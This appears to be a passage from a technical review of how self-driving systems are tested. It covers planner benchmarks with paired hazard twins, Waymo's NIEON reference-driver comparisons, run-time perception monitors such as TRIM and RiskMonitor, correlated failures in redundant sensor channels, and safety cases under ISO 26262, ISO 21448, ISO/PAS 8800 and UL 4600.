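| Alpamayo 2 Super | 9.8% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 5.8% | 18.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-Drive, without reinforcement learning | 0% | 7.9% | 24.7% |
| Recorded drivers | not applicable | 44.9% | 0% |
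| Always brake at 6 m/s² | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

Alpamayo is Nvidia's family of large driving models, and Qwen-Drive is a large vision-language model. The bottom row shows why the twin is necessary. Braking hard in every situation avoids 98 of the 100 real incidents and earns a perfect collision score on Euro NCAP, but it fails nearly all the twins. In the few twins it passes, the car was presumably already moving too slowly to lose enough speed to fail.

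The limit on braking also matters. BADAS-3.0 has no speed sensor in this test, and if it underestimates the car's speed, its plan starts at a lower speed than the car's. Without the limit, it would have avoided 56 of the 100 incidents instead of 46, some of them by braking harder than the tyres allow. Underestimating the speed also caused seven of its 12 failures on the twins.

The pass rates of 39% for the best planner and 45% for the human drivers don't show that the planner is nearly as good. The recorded drivers pass when the incident was a near-miss and fail when it was a collision, so their score depends on the mix of videos and would be zero if every video showed a crash. The set also leaves out drivers who slowed early and had no trouble, because nothing triggered their cameras. The planner's score is also uncertain, since 35 passes out of 89 give a 95% interval from about 30% to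 50%.

The twins also have a weakness, because they show ordinary driving with the hazard removed instead of made harmless. A planner that braked hard for every pedestrian near the road could pass both halves of a pair and still be unusable in a busy street. A stricter twin would keep the pedestrian and have her stop at the kerb.

On the Euro NCAP scenes, BADAS-3.0 passed 55 pairs at the last-chance instant, 115 a quarter of a second earlier and 135 half a second earlier. Many of its failures at the last instant were therefore plans that braked too gently or too late. Testing at only one moment would not show this.

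### Why changing the choice nearly doubled the pass rate

BADAS-3.0's network scores six candidate paths, ranging from hard braking to hard acceleration. It was trained to give the highest score to the path closest to what the recorded driver did, whether that driver braked in time or drove into a lorry. Hard braking is also rare in ordinary recordings, so the network learned to rank it low.

The safety selector is a small added network that corrects these scores. Its inputs are the planner's internal vector for each path, the path itself and the predicted collision risk. Suppose holding speed scores 2.0 and hard braking scores −1.0. In a risky scene, the selector might lower the score for holding speed by 2.5, to −0.5, and raise the score for hard braking by 1.5, to 0.5, so that hard braking is chosen. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the selector on 30,696 moments from about 9,100 videos,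 using moments for which they knew every road user's path. The correct choice for each moment was the path closest to the driver's among those that hit nobody.

The rest of the network stayed fixed, so the same six paths were available with and without the selector. With the selector, the pass rate rose from 20% to 39% on DCA-Bench and from 4.8% to 15.4% on the Euro NCAP scenes, while the failure rate on the twins stayed at 13.5%. So in many of the cases the planner failed without the selector, it had already produced a path that would have avoided the crash but had ranked another one higher. The selector barely affected ordinary driving, where the average distance between the chosen path and the driver's went from 2.71 to 2.73 metres.

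BADAS-3.0 may lead the other planners partly because it and its selector were trained on dashcam video, which resembles the test footage, while Alpamayo normally uses four or six cameras and was limited to one. On the Euro NCAP scenes, where each planner used its own camera arrangement, BADAS-3.0's lead over Alpamayo 2 Super was smaller, at 15.4% to 9.8%.

### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

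A collision rate of 10% could be good or bad, depending on how avoidable the collisions were. Waymo therefore compares its system with a model of a human driver in the same situations. The model, called NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used the model before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

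NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops:

response time = intercept + slope × time the surprising event takes to unfold

The modelled driver responds faster to a pedestrian who steps out suddenly than to a car that drifts gradually across a lane. Researchers fitted the line to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road. Raising the intercept makes the modelled driver respond more slowly, and at 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres before the brakes act for each extra tenth of a second. Waymo uses a lower intercept, and so a stricter standard, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

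After responding, NIEON brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, much like an earlier Japanese reference driver, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). It can also swerve, and the simulation keeps the best outcome from braking alone, swerving left and swerving right. A person would have to guess which to choose. No real driver is always as attentive as NIEON, so the standard is well above average human driving in these respects.

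The San Francisco and Phoenix test contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Another road user caused the conflict in every scenario. Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, Waymo's software had to do at least as well as NIEON in each group on both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events, and it did. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury reaches 5% for vehicle crashes, 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo (2022) summarised the results as "comparable or better performance than NIEON" but did not give collision counts by group. The company had written the scenarios, built the simulator and chosen the reference driver.

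In a smaller test, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, simulated 16 conflicts from fatal crashes between human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond with either Waymo's software or the alert-driver model NIEON. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, but both results suggest that an alert driver could have prevented many of these deaths.

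NIEON responds only once a conflict has begun, so it can't be used to answer the question the Santa Monica crash raised about the car's speed before the conflict. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, for Reference Driver, which can also anticipate danger and avoid entering the conflict.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that judges distance and closing speed from the apparent size of the other vehicle and how fast it grows. At half the distance, the same closing speed makes the image grow four times as fast, which is why drivers notice a braking car late when it is far ahead. The simulated driver at first expects others to follow the rules. Surprise builds up as events depart from that expectation, and once it passes a threshold, the driver makes a new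 plan that weighs collisions, safety margins, lane-keeping and comfort. The simulated driver takes 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested the unchanged model on a third situation, in which a car fails to give way at a junction, and it closely reproduced the responses of people in a driving simulator. This is decent evidence that the model is general, but the study covered only three situations, and the other vehicle never reacted to the driver in any of them. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check how demanding the reference driver is.

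### How far simulated results carry over

Ljungbergh and colleagues checked their renderer by giving each planner the original and the rendered images of the same 14 recordings. With rendered images, UniAD's average path error over three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and its nuScenes Detection Score fell from 0.490 to 0.489. The differences were larger for VAD, whose path error rose from 1.01 to 1.16 metres and whose detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413.

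Those recordings were unedited, and the rendered car stayed on its original route, which is where a renderer works best. The crash scenarios have no real images to compare with, so Ljungbergh and colleagues measured how often the planners detected the inserted target. Between 5 and 25 metres away, the detection rate was at least 83% in nearly every case. The exception was VAD in side scenarios at 15 to 25 metres, at 64%, because VAD covers only 15 metres to each side. The researchers counted a detection as correct if it was within 2 metres of the target, which is generous, since 2 metres can separate a near-miss from a crash. But the braking rule used the same detections and avoided most of the stationary crashes, so poor images can't explain why the planners hit stopped cars.

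Other gaps remain unmeasured. The renderer can't reproduce rain or anything that changes shape, including pedestrians, so NeuroNCAP can't test the scene with the woman and the van. It also produces visible errors very close to an object, which is where a swerving car ends up. The motion model leaves out tyre friction, suspension and brake delay. *Gen-NCAP* repairs some of the visual faults, such as blur and badly inserted objects, by passing the rendered video through a world model, and it offers 300 scenarios of eight unusual types.

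Waymo mostly avoids synthetic images by recording sensor data on a track and replaying them through new software. Engineers can alter the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording, so the drivers on the track never need to come dangerously close. They use fully simulated data when a track test would be too dangerous or impractical, such as at high speed or with a tram. The simulation also delays each program by the 95th percentile of its computing time on the road, so it does not cover the rare longer delays.

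Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software and soft dummies. The simulation passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does and if, in most cases, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. Errors in that direction make the software look worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better. But only pedestrian and cyclist dummies are soft enough to hit, so the check provides little evidence about crashes with cars, which make up half of the test. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with identical software, and each group's collision results nearly always stayed within 1.5% of the number of scenarios.

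### Which scenarios to run, and how much each should count

NeuroNCAP's average gives each of its three scenario types equal weight. On average, corrected VAD crashes in 50.7% of runs, and the braking rule that uses VAD's detections crashes in 68.7%. If 80% of real conflicts involved a stationary obstacle and 10% each came from the front and side, VAD would crash in 35% and the rule in 25%, reversing their ranking. Every run begins with a collision four seconds away, so neither average is a crash rate for ordinary driving.

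Waymo's test checks whether the software can handle each kind of conflict, and dividing the scenarios into 35 groups keeps a strong result in one from hiding a weak result in another. The test can't predict how many crashes the fleet will have, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

Within each group, scenarios in which NIEON always or never avoids a collision add little to the comparison. Kusano and colleagues check whether a group is informative by giving NIEON several different response times and testing whether the slower versions crash significantly more often. If they don't, the team adds scenarios. Concentrating on scenarios of intermediate difficulty can miss a computer's failures in situations that any person would handle, such as a stopped car in plain view. Waymo relies on other checks to find those failures, including simulated driving over large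 amounts of ordinary recorded traffic.

Ten features with five possible values each give nearly ten million scenarios, so nobody can run every combination. Waymo instead picks representative cases, starting from crash databases, recordings of human driving and data from its own cars. In these data, groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as around Chandler. The team added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, and one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

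An alternative is adaptive sampling, in which a program uses the system's earlier results to search for new scenarios likely to make it fail. This finds unknown weaknesses faster, but each software version then faces a different test, so engineers can't easily tell whether the new version is better. A fixed set of scenarios allows this comparison, though the collision count still needs interpretation. In one Waymo release, simulated collisions rose in a group of scenarios where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The new software was braking earlier and harder, while the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. NIEON's results also got worse, because the car's new behaviour affected when NIEON began to react. Compared with NIEON, the new version had only one additional collision, and Waymo went ahead without further tests.

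The best evidence on how well a scenario set covers real conflicts comes from road driving. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 test-driving events in which another road user caused the conflict and simulation showed that the car would have hit someone if the test driver had not taken over. The scenario set had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of the missing ones involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but to find out how many gaps remain, engineers would need to collect new events and count again.

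## Detecting perception failures while the car is driving

Tests before release don't cover every situation. For example, a quarter of the conflicts that Waymo reviewed had no equivalent in its scenario set. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, a component that checks another component during driving and raises an alarm when that component is likely to be wrong. The monitor has no correct answer to compare against while the car drives, so it relies on an indirect sign of error. Engineers have to choose that sign, set a threshold for the alarm and decide what the car does when the alarm goes off.

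### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | Sign of trouble | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's confidence | Scores are low | A missed object may have no score at all |
| Activations inside the network | The pattern resembles earlier failures | Retraining the network changes the patterns |
| Novelty of the input | The image or scan is unlike the training data | Unfamiliar scenes can be harmless, and familiar ones dangerous |
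| Agreement between sensors | Camera and lidar report different objects | Both can make the same mistake |
| The planned path | The path comes too close to another road user | The monitor may have no position for an undetected one |

The detector already outputs its confidence, so using it takes no extra computation, but it did worse than chance as a warning of missed objects in the TRIM tests described earlier. Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Using them requires access to the network's internals, and the audit by Advani and colleagues found that they may add no information beyond the output and the car's motion. A monitor of the planned path, such as RiskMonitor, has the advantage of ignoring errors that don't affect where the car is going.

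### Looking for missed objects

TRIM monitors the activations of CenterPoint, a lidar detector. CenterPoint turns each scan into hundreds of maps of the surroundings, and each map records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. TRIM reduces each map to its average, spread, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes these statistics from four successive frames, which cover 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector is missing a road user in the corridor ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues trained this network on 22,507 frames, of which 3,040 contained a miss, and left the detector unchanged.

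Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704 on the same test scenes. The best version scored 0.736 on the scenes that the team used for tuning, so changing the scenes affected the score more than adding frames did.

The cost in false alarms is high at every useful detection rate:

| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Good frames that it also flags |
|---|---|
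| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, TRIM flags about 872 of the 918 test frames with a miss, but also about 3,870 of the 5,101 without one. Only 18% of its alarms are correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. A car that reacted to every alarm would react in 79% of the test frames.

The alarm also doesn't show which object is missing or where it is, so the planner can't steer around it. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as a supporting signal to combine with other evidence. It is fast enough for this role, since its small network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and summarising the maps takes less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics card.

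TRIM can also predict misses slightly ahead of time. A version that used more of the detector's layers reached an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for a frame 1.5 seconds later. The later score may mostly reflect misses that last, rather than early warning of new ones. If the detector is missing a half-hidden cyclist now, it will probably still be missing the cyclist a second later.

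Another approach compares the detector with a second, more general network. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) monitored YOLOv8, a camera-based detector, using DINO, a vision network trained on general images without labels. Their monitor turns each network's features into a vector of 64 numbers. They trained it so that the two vectors point in the same direction when YOLOv8 has found everyone in the image and in different directions when it has missed someone, so the angle between them serves as the warning sign.

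The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people across all the test images, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The improvement comes entirely from setting hard images aside, since the monitor doesn't find anyone YOLOv8 missed. In a car, something else has to take over whenever the monitor rejects an image. The test used everyday photographs, which include far more close-ups and posed groups than a car's camera records.

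### Unfamiliar scenes

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input is from the data that a network was trained on. One common method stores the network's features for the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to their fifth-nearest neighbour in that set. If the distance is large, the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can build such a monitor without examples of failure, which helps when a system is new and has few of them.

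Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs have a weakness, which is that unfamiliar inputs are not always the dangerous ones. Xiong and colleagues cite a survey by Ferreira and colleagues that makes this point and argues for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. A detector may easily detect a lorry painted with a beach scene, even if the training data contains nothing like it, but detectors often miss a child half hidden by a parked car, which is a familiar sight.

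In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, YOLOv8 found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the images that each of three standard novelty monitors accepted, barely more than the 64.3% it found with no monitor. Most of its misses were evidently in images that looked normal. The novelty monitors did better on strange pictures such as sketches, where two of the three beat the monitor trained on failures. On pictures with rain, snow or fog, which matter more for driving, the monitor trained on failures scored 71%, against about 68% for the novelty monitors.

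Advani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they monitored LaneSegNet, the lane-mapping network. The best novelty score predicted inaccurate maps with an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.773 for a network trained on actual errors using the same features. The novelty score was still informative, since predicted lanes were off by an average of 0.66 metres in the frames it flagged and 0.47 metres in the others.

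### Comparing sensors

A function monitor checks whether independent perception programs agree. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, put one on a Volkswagen ID.3 that ran two networks, one using a camera and the other using lidar. The monitor works as follows:

1. It calculates a safety zone around the car from the speed, steering angle, braking distance and size of the car.
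2. It drops every detected object outside that zone.
3. It compares the remaining objects from the two networks by class, distance and size.
4. If the differences exceed limits set in a hazard analysis, it raises an alarm.

The monitor compares detections only in the zone that all the sensors cover, because their ranges and fields of view differ. If it compared everything, a car that only the lidar can detect would trigger an alarm every few seconds.

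In a car park, the team placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the car's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, and the lidar network detected no vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

In the full design, several networks vote and the majority overrules any network that disagrees. Two networks can't form a majority when they disagree, so the monitor can detect a conflict but can't resolve it. Stopping was sensible in this test because a box was in the way. If the same poster hung on a bus shelter at the edge of the zone, the car would stop unnecessarily.

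The team also tested a novelty monitor, using a person lying on the ground. The training data did not include this posture, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. The team then retrained the perception network with that recording and repeated the scene. The network recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the recording and retraining process works, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle a different person in a different position, because the repeat used the same scene. Both tests were demonstrations, with no count of detections or false alarms.

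### What the car does after an alarm

The right response depends on how urgent the alarm is and how often it is wrong. Slowing down is the mildest response. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 16 metres from 50 km/h and in 10 metres from 40 km/h. Passengers will hardly notice a 10 km/h reduction, so it suits unreliable signals such as TRIM's, as long as the alarm isn't on most of the time.

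The car can also switch to a second, simpler perception program, called a fallback path. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, this program uses no learned model. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits fixed shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. Its rules work the same way in scenes that the networks were never trained on, and engineers can check them line by line. But the rules have limits. For example, a person lying on the road is a poor match for an upright cylinder. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch from one path to the other.

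The same design adds the judgement of a remote operator, who receives the car's camera and lidar data and can change its driving mode, stop it, steer it or send somebody to the scene. Intervening takes at least several seconds, but the woman stepping out from behind the van is in front of the car after 1.5 seconds. An operator is therefore useful mainly once the car has stopped or slowed, for instance when it can't find a way through roadworks.

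The last resort is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop where and how the risk is acceptable. Choosing the place can be difficult, since a car that stops dead in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over can also cause harm, as when the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian. Xiong and colleagues describe work by Pek and colleagues that prepares the stop in advance. A program checks each planned path against predictions of what other road users will do, and if the path is unsafe, the car follows a fail-safe path to a standstill instead. The check relies on those predictions being accurate, which an end-to-end planner doesn't guarantee.

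### Braking when RiskMonitor raises an alarm

Xiong and colleagues tested the simplest strong response to an alarm, with the car braking at up to 6 metres per second squared from the first alarm until the run ended. The planner UniAD drove 1,000 runs in NeuroNCAP, the simulator whose scenarios put the car on a collision course. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Scenario | UniAD alone | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G | With overlap rule |
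|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Frontal | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

RiskMonitor-G, which combines the planner's tokens with the forecast positions of other road users, cut the average rate by nearly two-thirds. The overlap rule, which needs no training, achieved about three-quarters of that reduction. In the stationary and side scenarios it was almost as good as the learned monitor.

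The learned monitors' advantage came from the frontal scenarios, where an oncoming car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane, but 55.6% of the frontal runs with RiskMonitor-G still ended in a collision. Because the other car keeps moving, braking helps only if the ego vehicle stops early enough for the other car to miss it, so the alarm has to come sooner than for a stationary obstacle. RiskMonitor-T, which uses only tokens, did better in these runs, although it was worse at ranking risky moments overall. The frontal runs used only five recorded scenes, so the order of the two monitors could easily change with more. The table also counts a crash at 10 km/h the same as one at 50 km/h, so it leaves out any benefit from a slower impact.

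A larger problem is that every run contained a real danger. As with the rule that always brakes hard, a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would do very well, because the test does not penalize false alarms.

Even if needless emergency stops rarely cause crashes, they could do more harm than a monitor prevents. Suppose a car meets a situation like these once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor prevents 63% of the resulting collisions, as RiskMonitor-G did, but makes one needless emergency stop an hour. The car then makes about 16,000 needless stops for each collision prevented. If more than one in 16,000 of those stops causes an equally serious crash, for example because a van is following too closely, the monitor does more harm than good.

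One false alarm an hour would also be far better than RiskMonitor has achieved. In recordings of ordinary driving, it missed about half of UniAD's planned collisions even when the threshold allowed a false alarm every two minutes. Xiong and colleagues describe the braking trial as a proof of concept and do not claim that the system is ready for the road. To measure the danger of false alarms, engineers would have to run the monitor over many hours of uneventful driving and record how hard the car would have braked at each alarm and how close the vehicle behind was. As a next step, Xiong and colleagues suggest braking gently at a moderate risk and hard only at a high one, which could reduce that danger.

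### Correcting the estimate instead of stopping

A car can also keep driving while using a more cautious version of what it perceives. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried this in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another and stays in its lane. Two neural networks used camera images to estimate the distance to the car ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the angle to the lane.

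One method uses a network trained on about 5,000 pairs of perception estimates and true values, collected in varied weather. Given an estimate, the network returns a range of true situations that could have produced it. While the car drives, a program picks the riskiest situation in that range and passes it to the ordinary controller. For example, if the cameras estimate a gap of 30 metres in fog and the range runs from 24 to 33 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 24 metres.

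The tests covered 54 runs, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. When the controller received the true positions, all 54 were safe. With the camera networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe. Those runs took only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid failure just by driving very slowly.

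Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe, but the proof needs three assumptions:

- The controller is safe when perception is perfect. This held in all 54 runs.
- An action that is safe in the riskiest situation is also safe in the others. This is reasonable for the gap to the car ahead, because braking for 24 metres also works at 33. It is less obvious for steering, since the right correction near the left edge of a lane is wrong near the right edge.
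- The range always contains the true situation. In new test data it did so 91.2% of the time.

The researchers attribute the 12 failures to the last assumption. The steering method also seems to have mattered, since one method accounted for nine of the failures, another for three and the third for none. Perhaps some methods moved the car into positions where the range was less accurate. The experiment covers only one task, with one other vehicle and no pedestrians.

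### Two channels that fail together

A sensor comparison and a fallback path both depend on a second channel that works when the main one fails. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If 5% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, the calculation changes:

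- Shared misses: 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million.
- Coincidences among the rest: (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.9 in a million.

The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the figure for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects that both channels miss, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
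| 60% | 600 |

Common-cause misses would still limit the benefit of improving both channels. If each channel missed only 1 in 10,000 and 5% of the misses still had a common cause, the joint miss rate would fall tenfold, to about 5 in a million, instead of the hundredfold expected if the misses were independent.

Different sensors may fail almost independently because they work on different physical principles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Even when fog affects both camera and lidar, their errors tend to differ, because the camera misses objects and the lidar detects phantom ones in the reflections from droplets. The paper therefore assumes only approximate independence, in which the joint error rate is at most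 c times the product of the separate rates. The assumption is useful only if c is small, and in the example above c would have to be 51.

Experiments with neural networks suggest the opposite. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise letters and simple images. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when the two networks learned from the same data, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate data. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, shown in the last row of the table, the second channel removes only 40% of the misses. Training the networks to make different errors lowered the correlation but also made each network worse.

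*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared seven detectors on images from CARLA, counting both missed and phantom objects as errors. Two detectors from the same YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while two of different designs, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7.1%. On average, each detector in these pairs was wrong on about a fifth of objects, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 4%. Using different designs therefore removed much of the excess overlap, but not all of it. Even with five detectors, all five were wrong on 4.4% of objects.

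The benefit also depends on how the system combines the results. When Nagao and Machida accepted any object that at least one of the five detectors reported, the mean average precision was 0.563. When they required all five to agree, it fell to 0.410. The best single detector scored 0.588, higher than the combination under either rule.

Separately written versions of ordinary software can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program, and each version was tested on a million random inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and majority votes among three versions failed on 131. That two-thirds reduction is worth having, but if the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the votes would have failed on fewer than one input on average. Many of the shared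 failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The perception equivalent would be an object that is hard for any network to recognise, or a labelling rule that every network has learned.

None of these experiments used a real camera, lidar and radar together. Gottschalk and colleagues came closest, using views of three-dimensional digits from different directions in place of different sensors. The different views reduced the correlation, but not enough to save as much test data as independent channels would. Real sensors differ more than these views do, so their errors are probably less correlated. But some causes of error affect all the sensors, whichever ones are chosen. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the roof, and a wrong clock or an overloaded computer can delay all the channels.

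Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation between channels takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For the example above, showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million labelled objects without a single joint miss. Disproving independence takes much less data. With 100,000 labelled objects, independent channels would have a joint miss in about one test in ten, while channels with a 5% common cause would average about five joint misses per test.

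## Judging whether the evidence is enough to release the vehicle

A developer that has tested its detector, predictor, planner and run-time monitor has hundreds of separate results, none of which alone shows that the vehicle can drive safely without a human. Most developers connect the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that a truck is acceptably safe on one route, and divides it into narrower claims until a test or an analysis can support each one. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, notes in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) that the nuclear, aviation, rail and medical-device industries already use safety cases.

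### A safety case for one claim

Every driverless car needs to detect pedestrians in its path early enough to brake. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for a learned component with this job. Their system, SMIRK, is an emergency-braking program that runs only in a simulator and assumes that a human is driving. It works in four steps:

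1. Radar reports an object, and the program calculates the time to collision (TTC).
2. If the TTC is under 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. An anomaly detector rejects the image if it is too unlike the training data.
4. A few fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in 4 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 27 metres, which leaves about 2.6 seconds for the software and the brakes to respond. The table sets out the core of the argument.

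| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system detects pedestrians in the car's path early enough to brake |
| Stated use | Rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian |
| Requirements | Within 50 metres, misses in at most 7% of images; within 80 metres, at most one false detection per 1,000 images |
| Tests | 208,884 simulated images with people and objects absent from the training data; 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian |
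| Results | Misses in 3.2% of images; 0.15 false detections per 1,000 images; braking in all 25 drives, with a collision in two |
| Remaining risk | Partly visible pedestrians, of whom the system missed 22%; people who appear too close for braking to help |
| Assumptions | The radar reports every pedestrian; people are upright; the simulated images resemble what a real camera would record |

The anomaly detector accounts for most of the misses. Without it, SMIRK missed pedestrians in only 0.18% of the images within 50 metres, but it made 2.1 false detections per 1,000 images, twice the limit. With the anomaly detector, false detections almost disappeared, but misses became 18 times as common. Both rates were then within their limits, so the system passed.

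Whether this was a good trade-off depends on whether the car has a human driver. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as easier to control than a sudden needless stop, because the driver can still brake for the pedestrian but can do almost nothing about the stop. In a driverless car nobody can brake for a pedestrian the system misses, so a 7% limit would be far too lax.

Partly visible pedestrians made up only about 1% of the images within 50 metres, so the system's poor performance on them barely affects the average. The network alone missed 165 of them, the same as its total number of misses within 50 metres, so it probably missed nobody who was fully visible at that range. The simulated road has nothing to hide behind, so these people were presumably entering or leaving the camera's view. The stated use does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. A developer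 who wanted to extend the claim to that case would need new requirements and tests, because more images of roads with nothing to hide behind would not cover it.

The assumption about radar also matters, because radar has trouble detecting a person walking straight across the road. If the radar misses a pedestrian, so does the whole system, however good the network is. The safety case covers only the learned component, so a case for the whole car would need a separate claim about the radar, with its own tests.

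In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. At that speed, the car needs 18 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately. The detector worked as claimed, but the car still hit the pedestrian. A release decision therefore also needs a claim about the speed the planner chooses before anyone appears.

### What the standards require

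The method of rating hazards by severity and controllability comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Three other documents cover what that standard leaves out.

| Standard | Hazards it covers | What it requires for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in hardware and software | Protection against, for example, a memory error that corrupts the network's weights |
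| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as designed but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | A search for the conditions in which the detector misses people, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors by AI components | Requirements that engineers can trace to the needs of the whole vehicle, suitable data, tests, and checks after release |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Anything that affects the safety of a vehicle driving without human supervision | A place in the safety case for the whole vehicle, including the effects of faulty training data and simulations |

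Under ISO 26262, engineers also rate how often the situation arises, and the ratings together give a safety level from A to D. Hazards below level A are labelled QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary good practice. A low rating can mislead for learned components, because a network can run without any fault and still fail to recognise a person. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses a perception component in a driver-assistance system to show that a part rated QM can still cause the hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

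ISO 21448, which excludes deliberate attacks, divides dangerous scenarios into known and unknown ones. Engineers test the system on the known ones and change it if the results are not good enough. They then look for unknown ones, for example by driving in new places, and add whatever they find to the known set. The finding that reflective strips made two cars' emergency braking worse moved one such scenario from unknown to known. The work ends when the estimated chance of meeting another dangerous unknown scenario is small enough.

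ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs. Hawkins (2025) works through a stop-sign example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. Dividing that by the number of signs over that distance gives the allowed chance of missing one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to turn that chance into a requirement for single frames. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

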